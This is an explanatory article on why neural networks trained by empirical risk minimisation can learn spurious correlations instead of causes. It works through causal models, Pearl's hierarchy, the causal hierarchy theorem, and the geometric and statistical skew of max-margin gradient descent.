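# Why trained neural networks may fail to capture causes: spurious correlations, the number of possible solutions and the biases of gradient descent

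## What separates predicting an outcome from capturing its cause?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cow. Engineers train the network by running it on many examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs match the known answers. This training rewards correct predictions, and a network can predict an outcome correctly without capturing its cause. For example, the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Causal Representation Learning*), but importing storks would not produce more babies. Researchers disagree about whether networks that learn to predict also capture causes, and about what prevents this when they do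 not.

### How training works

Training usually starts from a fixed collection of n examples, each an input x paired with a label y. A loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output f(x) lies from the label, and the average loss over the collection is the empirical risk:

R(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means looking for the function with the smallest average loss on the training examples. These examples may come from several environments, such as different hospitals. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes the standard practice in that case, which is to pool all the examples, ignore which environment each one came from, and minimise the average loss over the pool. Pretraining a language model works the same way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word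 or word fragment as the label.

Gradient descent minimises the loss. For each weight, the computer calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times, normally using a small random batch of examples at each step.

A network's hypothesis space is the set of functions it can represent under some setting of its weights. The training data rule out only some of these functions. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, note that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one training finds. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one such function rather than another.

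Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, considers fitting a high-degree polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, to data points that lie on a straight line. Many choices of coefficients give curves that pass through every point but bend differently between them. Wilson adds a penalty to the loss, Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1, which penalizes the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. Minimizing the loss then selects the straight line, because it fits the data with the lowest penalty. The bent curves are still in the hypothesis space, and the method can select one if the data require it. A preference for functions that are simple by some stated measure is called simplicity bias. Wilson sets this bias explicitly through the penalty, whereas in neural networks much of the inductive bias comes from the architecture and from gradient descent itself.

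Engineers minimize a network's loss on the training examples because they want a small loss on new ones. The statistical guarantees that connect the two assume that the new examples come from the same distribution as the old. When they do not, there is a distribution shift. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect of such a shift with pictures from camera traps, the heat- or motion-activated cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They trained an image network of the time on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 20.83% of new pictures from those locations and 41.08% of pictures from nine other locations in the same region. The species were the same and the overall mix of animals was similar, but the backgrounds and lighting were different.

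### Sun, shorts and ice cream

A structural causal model is a set of equations saying how each variable comes about from its direct causes and from chance. Kirk and Krueger (2022), in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, use an example that needs only three variables: whether the sun shines, whether a person wears shorts, and whether that person buys ice cream. As equations:

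- Sun := U₁
- Shorts := f(Sun, U₂)
- Ice cream := g(Sun, U₃)

The sign := marks an assignment, in which the right-hand side produces the left. Unlike an ordinary equation, an assignment changes meaning when its sides are swapped. Sunshine leads people to wear shorts, but the reversed assignment would mean that wearing shorts makes the sun shine. The U terms stand for everything the model leaves to chance, such as a shortage of trousers or a plan to exercise. The standard definition requires them to be independent of one another.

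Shorts do not appear in the equation for ice cream, and neither causes the other. The two still correlate in any record of the person's days because sunshine promotes both. The sun is a confounder, which means a common cause of two variables.

Imagine an observer indoors who cannot see the weather but sees the person walk past in shorts. Shorts are evidence of sunshine, and sunshine makes ice cream more likely. The observer should therefore expect

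P(ice cream ∣ shorts) = Σ P(ice cream ∣ weather) × P(weather ∣ shorts),

where the sum runs over sunny and cloudy weather. Now imagine that an ice cream seller persuades the person to put on shorts every day. This is an intervention, written do(shorts): it sets a variable from outside and cuts the link to its usual causes. In the model, the equation for shorts gives way to "Shorts := yes" and the other two equations stay as they were. Shorts no longer carry any information about the sky, so the weather keeps its ordinary frequencies:

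P(ice cream ∣ do(shorts)) = Σ P(ice cream ∣ weather) × P(weather)

That is the person's average rate of buying ice cream, so the seller has gained nothing. The two formulas differ in one factor, which is P(weather ∣ shorts) for someone who watches and P(weather) for someone who acts.

A network trained by ERM on records of clothing and purchases will approximate P(ice cream ∣ shorts), which is a correct prediction for people who choose their own clothes. It becomes an error when someone uses it to decide what to do. Kirk and Krueger call a model causally confused when it mistakes a correlate of an outcome for its cause. They add that real shorts may have a weak effect, possibly a negative one, since a person in shorts is already cooler. The equation for ice cream would then need a small term for shorts, and a negative effect would make the seller's plan slightly worse.

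### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do notation, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) labels each level by its activity: seeing, doing and imagining.

| Level | Expression | The question in the example |
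|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | P(y ∣ x) | This person is wearing shorts. How likely is an ice cream? |
| Intervention (doing) | P(y ∣ do(x)) | How likely is an ice cream if someone puts shorts on this person? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | P(yₓ ∣ x′, y′) | This person wore shorts and bought an ice cream. Would the same have happened in trousers? |

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) pairs association with supervised and unsupervised learning, the usual ways of training on a fixed data set. It pairs intervention with multi-armed bandits, programs that try actions and adjust to the rewards.

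A counterfactual is harder to answer than an intervention because it concerns a particular case whose outcome is already known. For example, we might ask whether a person who bought an ice cream on a sunny day would have bought one if it had been cloudy. For people in general, the answer is the rate of buying on cloudy days. But this person's purchase is also evidence about U₃, which includes how much they like ice cream. The calculation keeps this information about U₃, sets the sun to "no" and works out the equation for ice cream again. If liking ice cream makes people more likely to buy it in all weathers, the probability for this person is higher than the general rate. An experiment cannot measure that probability directly because, as Pearl observes, nobody can take patients who have had a drug and run the same trial on them as if they had not.

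Anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions, and anyone who can answer those can answer questions about associations, but the reverse does not hold. A formal proof shows that no amount of passively observed data can by itself settle what an intervention would do. Pearl concluded from this in 2018 that deep learning works at the level of association, alongside textbook curve-fitting, and that a cleverer training objective would not move it beyond that level as long as the system optimised some property of the observed data. He was writing before large language models, whose training text includes much human writing about causes, experiments and their results.

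### What "capturing causality" can mean

The question of whether a network captures causality may be about the features it uses, the questions it can answer, or its internal workings. A network can capture causality in one of these senses but not in another.

The usual example of a network learning the wrong feature comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network that sorts the pictures by the colour of the ground makes few errors in training but fails on a cow on a beach. This is a thought experiment, but it draws on a test with real photographs. Beery and colleagues had run pictures of cows through Clarifai, a commercial tagging service. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, the top five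 labels did not include "cow", and the closest label for either was "mammal".

The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, an association in the training data that fails when the setting changes or someone intervenes. Moving a cow onto sand, for example, removes the grass but doesn't change the animal. The grass in the photograph is a spurious feature, a part of the input that predicts the label only through such a correlation. "Green means cow" is a shortcut, a decision rule that uses spurious features and does well on data like the training data. It correctly labels the majority group of training examples, where background and label agree, but mislabels the minority group, the few cows on sand and camels on grass. The animal's shape is a reliable feature because its relation to the label holds in every setting considered.

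More recent systems still make errors of this kind. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 124 multiple-choice questions about pictures that contain a misleading object or context. For instance, a model shown an umbrella held up in sunshine may answer that the weather is rainy. All 15 models tested, which take both images and text and include GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. The gap is partly due to selection, since the questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes. On newly generated pictures with the same misleading features, accuracy was higher but still only 23% to 51%. Developers have released much stronger models since. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports an error similar to the cow example in CLIP, an older and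 widely used model that matches pictures with captions. Railway tracks strongly elicit "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the object in the picture is something else. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which presents a method for finding such associations, still describes models of this type as prone to them.

A feature can reliably predict a label without causing it. If the label records which animal stood in front of the camera, the cow-shaped patch of pixels is an effect of the cow, and retouching the photograph would change the patch but not the animal. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, pointed out that learning problems need not predict effect from cause, and *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that classifiers more often seemed to predict a cause from its effects. Arjovsky and colleagues close their paper with a dialogue between two students,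 one of whom argues that the pixels do cause the label, because the label is really a word that a human annotator chose after looking at the picture. The two readings concern different labels, the animal itself and the annotator's word for it, and shape is a good feature for predicting either.

Reliable features do not guarantee right answers about interventions either. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, and Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides fairly well from brightness alone. But lighting the beach with floodlights would not change the tide. Statisticians call this correlation spurious because it is not causal. In a survey of the literature, Bell and Wang found that machine-learning researchers seldom use a formal causal definition. They ask instead whether a correlation is relevant to the task, holds up on new data, resembles what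 a human would use, or does harm. Brightness is a reliable feature for forecasting tides if the model only ever encounters ordinary nights, but it is spurious for anyone who wants to change the tide.

To have an internal model of the mechanism, the network would also need to contain, in its weights and the values it computes along the way, parts that correspond to the sun, the shorts and the ice cream and that combine as the equations do. Correct answers alone do not establish this, because a system might produce them by reproducing what people have written. In the online discussion of Kirk and Krueger's essay, one reader argued that a model with enough human text to learn from would have to pick up general principles, such as that correlation is not causation, along with particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides. Taking this as a claim about behaviour, Krueger agreed that models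 would probably learn to imitate human talk about causes and that this takes some causal reasoning, though he doubted that the result would be robust. He was much more sceptical of it as a claim about how the system reasons internally, though he found it plausible.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

Neural networks can represent causal models. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proved that for any structural causal model there is a version built from neural networks that agrees with it at all three of Pearl's levels. It also showed that the limits of observation apply to neural versions too, because one can match the true model exactly on association and still differ from it on interventions. A large enough hypothesis space therefore contains a setting of the weights that correctly represents how the sun, the shorts and the ice cream are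 causally related. But training has to find that setting, and ERM on passively collected data scores only the fit to associations. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) make the related point that once networks can represent practically any function, we have to study the bias that comes from the optimisation.

Researchers give three main reasons why training might miss the causal solution. First, a right causal model and a wrong one may fit data gathered without intervention equally well, even with unlimited examples. Second, gradient descent may favour correlations that are easy to learn, such as the colour of the ground, over reliable features that are harder to extract. Finally, so many functions may fit the same data that training is unlikely to find the causal one.

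## Can data collected without intervening show what causes what?

Suppose that researchers record how much each of many people exercises, X, and how good their mood is, Y. They rescale both measurements to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and find a correlation of 0.8. Perhaps exercise improves mood:

- X := U₁, where U₁ has variance 1
- Y := 0.8X + U₂, where U₂ has variance 0.36

Or perhaps a good mood gets people to exercise:

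- Y := V₁, where V₁ has variance 1
- X := 0.8Y + V₂, where V₂ has variance 0.36

The noise terms are independent, average 0 and follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In the first model, the variance of Y is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. In the second model, the same sum gives X a variance of 1, and the covariance is again 0.8. Averages, variances and covariance determine a joint Gaussian distribution, so both models assign the same probability to any set of records the researchers could collect, however many people they cover.

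The two models predict different results for interventions. If someone gets people to exercise two standard deviations more than average, do(X=2), the first model gives an expected mood of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. In the second, the intervention replaces the equation for X and does not affect mood, so the expected mood is 0. A network trained by ERM to predict mood from exercise would learn f(x) = 0.8x under both models, with an average squared error of 0.36. Its prediction of 1.6 is right for people who choose to exercise that much, whichever model is true.

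If hidden common causes are possible, the expected mood under do(X=2) could be any number. Let Y := bX + E, where E collects everything else that affects mood, and suppose that sleep affects both E and exercise. The expected mood under do(X=2) is then 2b, but b can't be determined from the data. We know only that the covariance of X and Y is 0.8, and that this is the sum of b and the covariance of X and E. If b = 0, exercise has no effect on mood and the whole correlation is due to sleep. If b = −0.5, exercise worsens people's mood, but those who sleep well exercise so much more that exercise and good mood are still positively correlated.

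### What correlations can rule out

With three or more variables, passive records can exclude some causal structures. A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with arrows from its direct causes. In the earlier example, the graph is Shorts ← Sun → Ice cream. Shorts and ice cream correlate overall, but not among sunny days alone or cloudy days alone. Shorts → Sun → Ice cream and Ice cream → Sun → Shorts imply the same pattern. Graphs that imply the same pattern of independence are called Markov equivalent. Shorts → Sun ← Ice cream is not equivalent to the other three, because it makes shorts and ice cream independent overall and generally correlated within each kind of weather. The person's records would exclude that graph, but not Shorts → Sun → Ice cream, in which putting on shorts brings out the sun. People reject that graph because of what they already know about the sun.

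*Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) explains that independence tests cannot show more than this when examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, even if there are infinitely many of them. For two variables, these tests show only whether the two are related.

Even a complete lack of correlation does not by itself show that one variable has no effect on another. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes records in which half the patients receive a treatment, half recover, and the two are independent. The treatment may be useless, but the same records would arise if a quarter of the patients could recover only with the treatment and none of them happened to get it. In that case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. Methods that infer causal graphs from independence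 patterns therefore assume faithfulness, meaning that no effects cancel out in this way.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues also proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns whether one of Pearl's three levels collapses to a lower one. For a given true model, a level collapses if every model that agrees with the true model on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher one. If intervention collapsed to association, observing would be enough to predict the results of acting. The theorem states that if we draw a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse is zero.

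The result has no exceptions for the step from association to intervention. The proof constructs a rival to any true model. If some of the variables are related, a single hidden variable in the rival produces all the observed variables, so none of them affects another. If none are related, the rival contains a masked effect like the one in the treatment example.

Bareinboim and colleagues add that this does not make causal inference impossible in general, because data can answer causal questions when combined with knowledge about how they arose. Another of their examples can illustrate this. A quarter of the patients with some disease have a natural resistance to it. With a certain drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Nobody records resistance, but 95% of resistant patients have hypertension, and none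 of the others do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But only 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would survive if nobody did.

A network trained to predict survival from the drug alone would learn the 74% and the 32%. Suppose, however, that the records include hypertension, and that we know the doctors went by this symptom and otherwise chose at random. Then treated and untreated patients with the same symptom are alike in their resistance, and we can compare them. About 24% of patients have hypertension, and all of those who took the drug survived. Of the treated patients without it, 1.6% survived. Weighting the two rates by how common each group is gives

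0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 ≈ 0.25,

which is the correct result of treating everyone. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 40%. But the records do not show how the doctors decided. If they had also gone by how strong a patient looked, and nobody had written that down, the calculation could have given a wrong answer.

A more powerful network does not remove this limit. *The Causal-Neural Connection* shows that the theorem also holds for neural causal models, because a hypothesis space large enough to include the true model also includes others that fit the same data but predict different effects of interventions.

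The same paper then supplies the missing knowledge as a causal graph. Each variable gets its own small network, which receives only the variables that the graph lists as its causes, and variables with a hidden common cause share a source of noise. The algorithm trains two such models to fit the same data, one with the largest possible effect of an intervention and the other with the smallest. If the two effects are equal, the graph and the data together determine the effect. For exercise and mood, with a hidden common cause allowed, the two effects would be far apart. Simulations on eight graphs, four of which allow the data to determine the effect, supported the method.

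### Why more data may not help

Kirk and Krueger argued in 2022 that ERM on a fixed data set can leave a model causally confused however large and varied the data are. In their version of the ice cream example, the model can observe shorts but not the weather. A person in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time in sunshine and 25% of the time without it. The correct prediction for someone in shorts is therefore

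P(ice cream ∣ shorts) = 0.90 × P(sun ∣ shorts) + 0.25 × P(no sun ∣ shorts).

In a town where 80% of the people wearing shorts are in sunshine, this comes to 77%. In a cloudier town, where 20% of them are, it comes to 38%. If a training set contains equally many shorts-wearers from each town, a model trained with ERM predicts 57.5%, almost 20 points off in both places. Collecting more records in the same proportions only makes the estimate of 57.5% more precise. Adding records from the town where the model will be used helps only to the extent that it raises that town's share of the training set.

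Kirk and Krueger's essay weights the two rates by P(sun), the overall frequency of sunshine, but should weight them by P(sun ∣ shorts). Suppose that in the sunny town the sun shines 60% of the time, and that people wear shorts 80% of the time in sunshine and 30% of the time without it. Then 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 80% of those in shorts are in sunshine, and the correct prediction is 0.90 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 77%. The essay's formula gives 0.90 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 64%. That is P(ice cream ∣ do(shorts)), which answers the ice cream seller's question about the effect of an intervention, whereas the observer wants a prediction. The essay's argument still holds, because P(sun ∣ shorts) also varies with the climate.

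The argument adapts a remark in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which considers training data from every possible intervention on the inputs. Even then, ERM does not in general recover the mechanism that produces the label, because the result depends on how much of the data comes from each environment. The paper's example is a set of handwritten digits coloured so that colour predicts the label better than shape does. If nearly all the data come from such environments, ERM will produce a model that uses colour, even though the rest of the data contradict the link between colour and label.

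Kirk and Krueger's example contains two separate problems. The first is distribution shift between the towns, which environment labels would solve because a network given the town's name could learn to predict 77% in one and 38% in the other. The second is that this network would still mislead the seller in the sunny town, where the 77% would suggest a better return than the 64% that the plan would achieve. Labels help with the second problem only if the training method also uses the difference between 77% and 38%, which is a sign that something other than shorts affects the outcome. Some methods search for causes in this way.

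The argument also requires that unobserved factors keep the training loss above zero. Kirk and Krueger assume that this holds for large-scale pretraining. That assumption seems safe for text, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one.

### Can a network infer the weather?

Kirk and Krueger concluded that, without environment labels, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) "can never learn a non-causally confused model". One reader objected that a deep network can discover variables missing from its input, such as a common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. Kirk and Krueger answered that training on fixed data could produce candidates for such variables, but identifying the correct variables or values would require environment labels or data from interventions. The reader had also cited Gregor Mendel, who inferred that hereditary factors exist without being able to observe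 them. They replied that Mendel had needed to intervene, and he did deliberately cross his pea plants.

The reader is right about prediction whenever the rest of the input reveals the weather. Suppose that sunglasses and sun hats are each nine times as common in sunshine as without it, and that neither is otherwise connected with ice cream or the rest of a person's clothing. The table gives the chance of an ice cream for someone wearing all the listed items. The last column gives the best single prediction for a training set with equal numbers of shorts-wearers from each town.

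| Items in the input | Sunny town | Cloudy town | ERM on both towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorts | 77.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Shorts, sunglasses | 88.2% | 70.0% | 83.5% |
| Shorts, sunglasses, sun hat | 89.8% | 86.9% | 89.2% |

With two clues, the prediction is less than three points off in either town, and nobody had to label the towns or the weather. If the input contains no such clues, the first row applies, and Kirk and Krueger are right.

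Other examples from the same environment can also serve as clues. A network that processes a hundred passers-by from one town can estimate how sunny it is there from the share wearing shorts. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Context is Environment* with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each training sequence contained images from a single environment, so the network could use the earlier images, without their labels, to classify the next one. On a data set of handwritten characters, where each writer was an environment, the network reached 87.8% accuracy for new writers after 100 earlier images, compared with 79.3% for ordinary ERM. Accuracy fell to 80.9% when the training sequences mixed writers.

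The grouping of the data had therefore supplied much of the information that environment labels would give. On two of the other three data sets, however, mixing made almost no difference, so grouping can't explain the gains there. Documents group text in a similar way, since the words in one document usually share an author and a subject. Kirk and Krueger's "never" is too strong for data that keep such groupings, though it is more accurate for a shuffled pool. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) showed in *ZIN* that without a division into environments, a method can learn the features whose relation to the label stays constant only if it has a further inductive bias or extra information.

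None of this settles what would happen under an intervention. In the last row of the table, shorts hardly matter any more, because the other clothes already reveal the weather. A network that gives shorts little weight would be correct about the seller's plan. But in a different town, wearing shorts might lead people to walk to the beach, where a kiosk sells the ice cream. If the input shows who is at the beach, shorts again add nothing to the prediction, but persuading people to wear them would now sell more ice cream. The graphs Shorts ← Sun → Ice cream and Shorts → Beach → Ice cream have the same shape apart from one reversed arrow, and they are Markov equivalent. The reply is right on this point, because a network can infer the middle variable perfectly and still have no evidence about the direction of that arrow.

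A network trained only on data collected without intervening may still capture the true causes. If two models fit the data equally well, the fit is no reason to prefer the true one, but training may still produce it because of some other bias.

### Assumptions that break the tie

One such assumption is that the noise is additive and independent of the cause. Suppose X is the result of rolling one die and Y is the total after rolling a second. If X is 3, Y is equally likely to be any number from 4 to 9, and the spread is just as wide for every other X. But the spread of X depends on Y, since a total of 2 means that X was 1, while a total of 7 leaves all six values possible. No model of the form X := aY + c + noise, with noise independent of Y, can reproduce this. If we know that one variable causes the other and that the noise assumption holds, we can infer from the dice records that X is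 the cause.

For straight-line relationships, this clue disappears only if the noise is Gaussian. In the exercise example, the leftover variance is 0.36 in both directions, whatever the value of the other variable. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021), every linear model with continuous non-Gaussian noise can be learned from passive observation alone, provided there are no hidden common causes. Curved relationships with additive noise usually leave a similar asymmetry, even when the noise is Gaussian. If hidden common causes are allowed and nothing else restricts the model, passive data can never determine it. For instance, a single hidden variable could produce both the first die and the total with exactly the observed frequencies.

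Time order is a simpler assumption. If researchers measure exercise in the morning and mood in the evening, the mood cannot have caused the exercise. This rules out one of the two original models, but the previous night's sleep could still affect both exercise and mood. Ibeling and Icard proved that a version of the hierarchy theorem still holds when the order of all the variables is known.

Data labelled by environment can also show which of two variables is the cause. Suppose exercise improves mood as in the first model, but exercise varies more in a second city, with a variance of 4. The slope for predicting mood from exercise is 0.8 in both cities, because the mechanism is the same. The slope for predicting exercise from mood is 0.8 in the first city but 3.2 / 2.92 ≈ 1.1 in the second. If we can assume that the cities differ in how the cause is distributed but not in how it produces its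 effect, the constant slope identifies exercise as the cause.

Guo and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem for variables with finitely many values. The theorem requires that a cause and the mechanism producing its effect vary independently from one environment to another. Under that condition, data grouped by environment can distinguish "X causes Y" from "Y causes X", which pooled data cannot. The different models with hidden common causes still can't be distinguished from each other.

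Data can sometimes refute assumptions like these. The dice records, for example, rule out additive independent noise in the reverse direction. But Ibeling and Icard conclude that assumptions strong enough to justify causal inference are "statistically unverifiable in principle", so some of the support for them has to come from outside the data, such as from an experiment or knowledge of how the data arose. Ordinary ERM includes none of these assumptions explicitly, and when several causal models fit equally well, the network's inductive bias determines which of them, if any, the trained network resembles.

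## Why use a spurious feature when a reliable one predicts perfectly?

A spurious feature can improve accuracy when the reliable one is noisy. Suppose the label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and that the animal's shape and the background each supply a number equal to y plus independent Gaussian noise. The noise has a variance of 1 for the shape and 4 for the background. The most accurate classifier weights each number by one over its noise variance, so it adds a quarter of the background value to the shape value and takes the sign of the result. This classifier is right 86.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for shape alone. If cows and camels then swap backgrounds, its accuracy falls to 74.9%.

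ERM is working as intended here, since the background improves predictions on data like the training data. But the benefit shrinks as the shape becomes less noisy. If the shape's variance is 0.01, the best classifier gives the shape 400 times as much weight as the background. Yet networks still use the grass to recognize cows, even though the animal is clearly visible in most photographs.

### Tasks that ought to be easy

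To find out why, Nagarajan and colleagues defined a class of tasks with as few complications as possible. They imposed five conditions, each of which excludes a simpler explanation for failure:

- The reliable features determine the label perfectly in every environment.
- The reliable features have the same distribution in every environment. Otherwise the test could contain harder animals than the training set did, such as half-hidden camels.
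- Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the reliable ones. Once we know that a picture shows a camel, the background tells us nothing more about the camel's shape.
- The spurious feature takes only two values in training, +B and −B, like green and yellow ground. This excludes large numbers of weak spurious features that add up to a strong one. In one experiment, a network learned to classify handwritten digits that came with an extra layer of pixels, each of which matched the label in only 55% or 60% of cases. Its accuracy fell to zero when all these pixels pointed to the wrong class.
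- The input lists the reliable and spurious features separately. In another experiment, the researchers drew a line across one colour channel of each photograph, where it mixed with the picture. When they brightened the line, the accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image network, dropped by at least 27%. The brighter line did no harm if the channel contained nothing else.

A classifier can rely on a spurious feature even when the task meets all five conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues split the MNIST handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and turned each image into 50,000 random features so that a linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly. They then added a two-valued "background" feature. The more strongly it correlated with the label in training, the worse the classifier performed when they reversed the correlation.

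### The max-margin classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. An example's margin is this total multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the classification is correct. Data are linearly separable if some choice of weights gives every training example a positive margin, and usually many choices do. The max-margin classifier separates the classes with the widest gap. Equivalently, among the weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, it uses those with the smallest squared norm (the sum of their squares).

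The simplest task that meets the five conditions has one reliable feature, equal to y, and a background equal to yB for the majority group and −yB for the minority. That makes four distinct points: cows and camels, each on grass and on sand. With a weight of a on the reliable feature and b on the background, the requirements are

a + Bb ≥ 1 for the majority and a − Bb ≥ 1 for the minority.

Adding the two inequalities gives a ≥ 1, so the smallest weights are a = 1 and b = 0. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the background no weight. This holds even if 99% of the cows stand on grass, because the classifier depends on where the points lie, not on how many examples share each point.

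This matters because gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier even though nobody asks it to. The usual loss for classification, the logistic loss, is log(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with margin m. It keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero, so on separable data the weights grow for as long as training continues. The predicted class depends only on the proportions between the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the weights are

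w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin solution and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The proportions therefore approach those of ŵ. This holds for any linearly separable data and any starting point, provided the steps are small enough.

This happens because an example's influence on the next step is roughly proportional to e^(−m), where m is its margin. An example with a margin of 10 has about 22,000 times as much influence as one with a margin of 20. As the weights grow, their direction comes to depend almost entirely on the examples nearest the boundary, which are also the ones that fix the widest gap. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that the result depends on how quickly the loss falls for large margins. It fails for losses that fall much more slowly than the logistic loss.

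### Geometric skew

The four points leave out that, in real data, some animals are harder to recognise than others. Suppose the reliable feature has a value of 1 in the direction of the label when the animal is clearly visible, but only 0.2 for the 1% of animals that are partly hidden. The background value is +1 when it agrees with the label and −1 when it does not. A set of 990 majority examples will almost certainly include a partly hidden animal, while a set of 10 minority examples has a 90% chance of including none.

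A classifier that uses only the reliable feature needs a weight of 5 to give the hidden animals a margin of 1, which means a squared norm of 25. If it also uses the background, the requirements are

0.2a + b ≥ 1 for a hidden majority animal and a − b ≥ 1 for a visible minority animal.

The smallest weights that satisfy both are a = 5/3 and b = 2/3, with a squared norm of about 3.2. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background, although shape alone predicts every label. If a hidden animal appears on the wrong background, its margin is 0.2 × 5/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the classifier gets it wrong. A single hidden animal in the minority group would have prevented this by adding the requirement 0.2a − b ≥ 1. The smallest weights would then be a = 5 and b = 0.

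Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric skew. It arises when the reliable features can classify the minority group with much smaller weights than they need for the whole training set. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they found that the weights needed to fit the data grow with the number of examples. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder cases, but they did not prove this. Let κ be the norm needed for the minority group divided by the norm needed for all the data, using reliable features only. For B = 1, and leaving out some small corrections, they proved that the weight on the spurious feature satisfies

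1 − 2√κ ≤ b ≤ 1/κ − 1.

As the minority group shrinks, κ approaches 0 and b must be close to or above 1. With no skew, κ is 1 and b cannot be positive. In the example with hidden animals, κ is 1/5, so the bounds place b only between about 0.1 and 4. The bounds show the trend but are too loose to predict how much a given classifier will rely on a spurious feature.

The same thing happened with medical data. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a max-margin classifier to separate people with lower and higher levels of obesity, using 20 features such as height, weight and habits. Trained on the original data, it classified every test case correctly. They then selected a training set in which use of public transport matched the label for 581 people and differed from it for 10. A classifier trained on this set was right for 99.5% of the test cases in which public transport matched the label, but only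 57.2% of the others.

The geometric argument also accounts for some failures in deep networks. In one version of CIFAR-10, a coloured line matched the class in half of the training images, and a ResNet lost at least 10% in accuracy when the correlation changed. Another experiment used 18,000 pictures of cats and dogs, all tinted blue except for about 20 tinted green. The tint was unrelated to the animal, so a table of colours and labels would show no correlation, yet accuracy fell by at least 20% when all the test pictures were green. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this drop to the difference between the blue and green channels, which is a slightly dimmer copy of the image in a bluish picture and a negative of it in a greenish one. A network that uses this difference does well on nearly all the training pictures but badly on green ones.

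### Statistical skew

Even without hard cases, training can leave a classifier dependent on the background because it stops after a finite time. Take the four points again with B = 1, and let p be the share of examples in the majority group. Nagarajan and colleagues solved this case exactly for very small steps and the loss e^(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss when margins are large. The average loss is

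p e^(−(a+b)) + (1 − p) e^(−(a−b)),

and gradient descent from zero gives

a + b = ln(1 + 2pt) and a − b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t),

where t is the number of steps times their size. The reliable weight a grows without limit, roughly as ln t. The spurious weight b rises early and levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.1 for p = 0.9. It never falls, so its share declines only because a keeps growing. The table gives the ratio b/a.

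| Training time t | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The ratio eventually goes to zero, as the max-margin result requires, but for p = 0.9 a thousand times more training only cuts it from 0.17 to 0.08. A ratio of 0.17 causes no errors on the four original points, but it would cause one if the test contained a background six times as strong, or an animal whose reliable feature had a value below 0.17.

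Nagarajan and colleagues call this statistical skew, because it comes from the numbers of examples. At the start of training all examples have the same loss, so the first steps follow the average correlation between each feature and the label, which is 2p − 1 for the background. Later steps are much smaller and take a very long time to offset the first ones.

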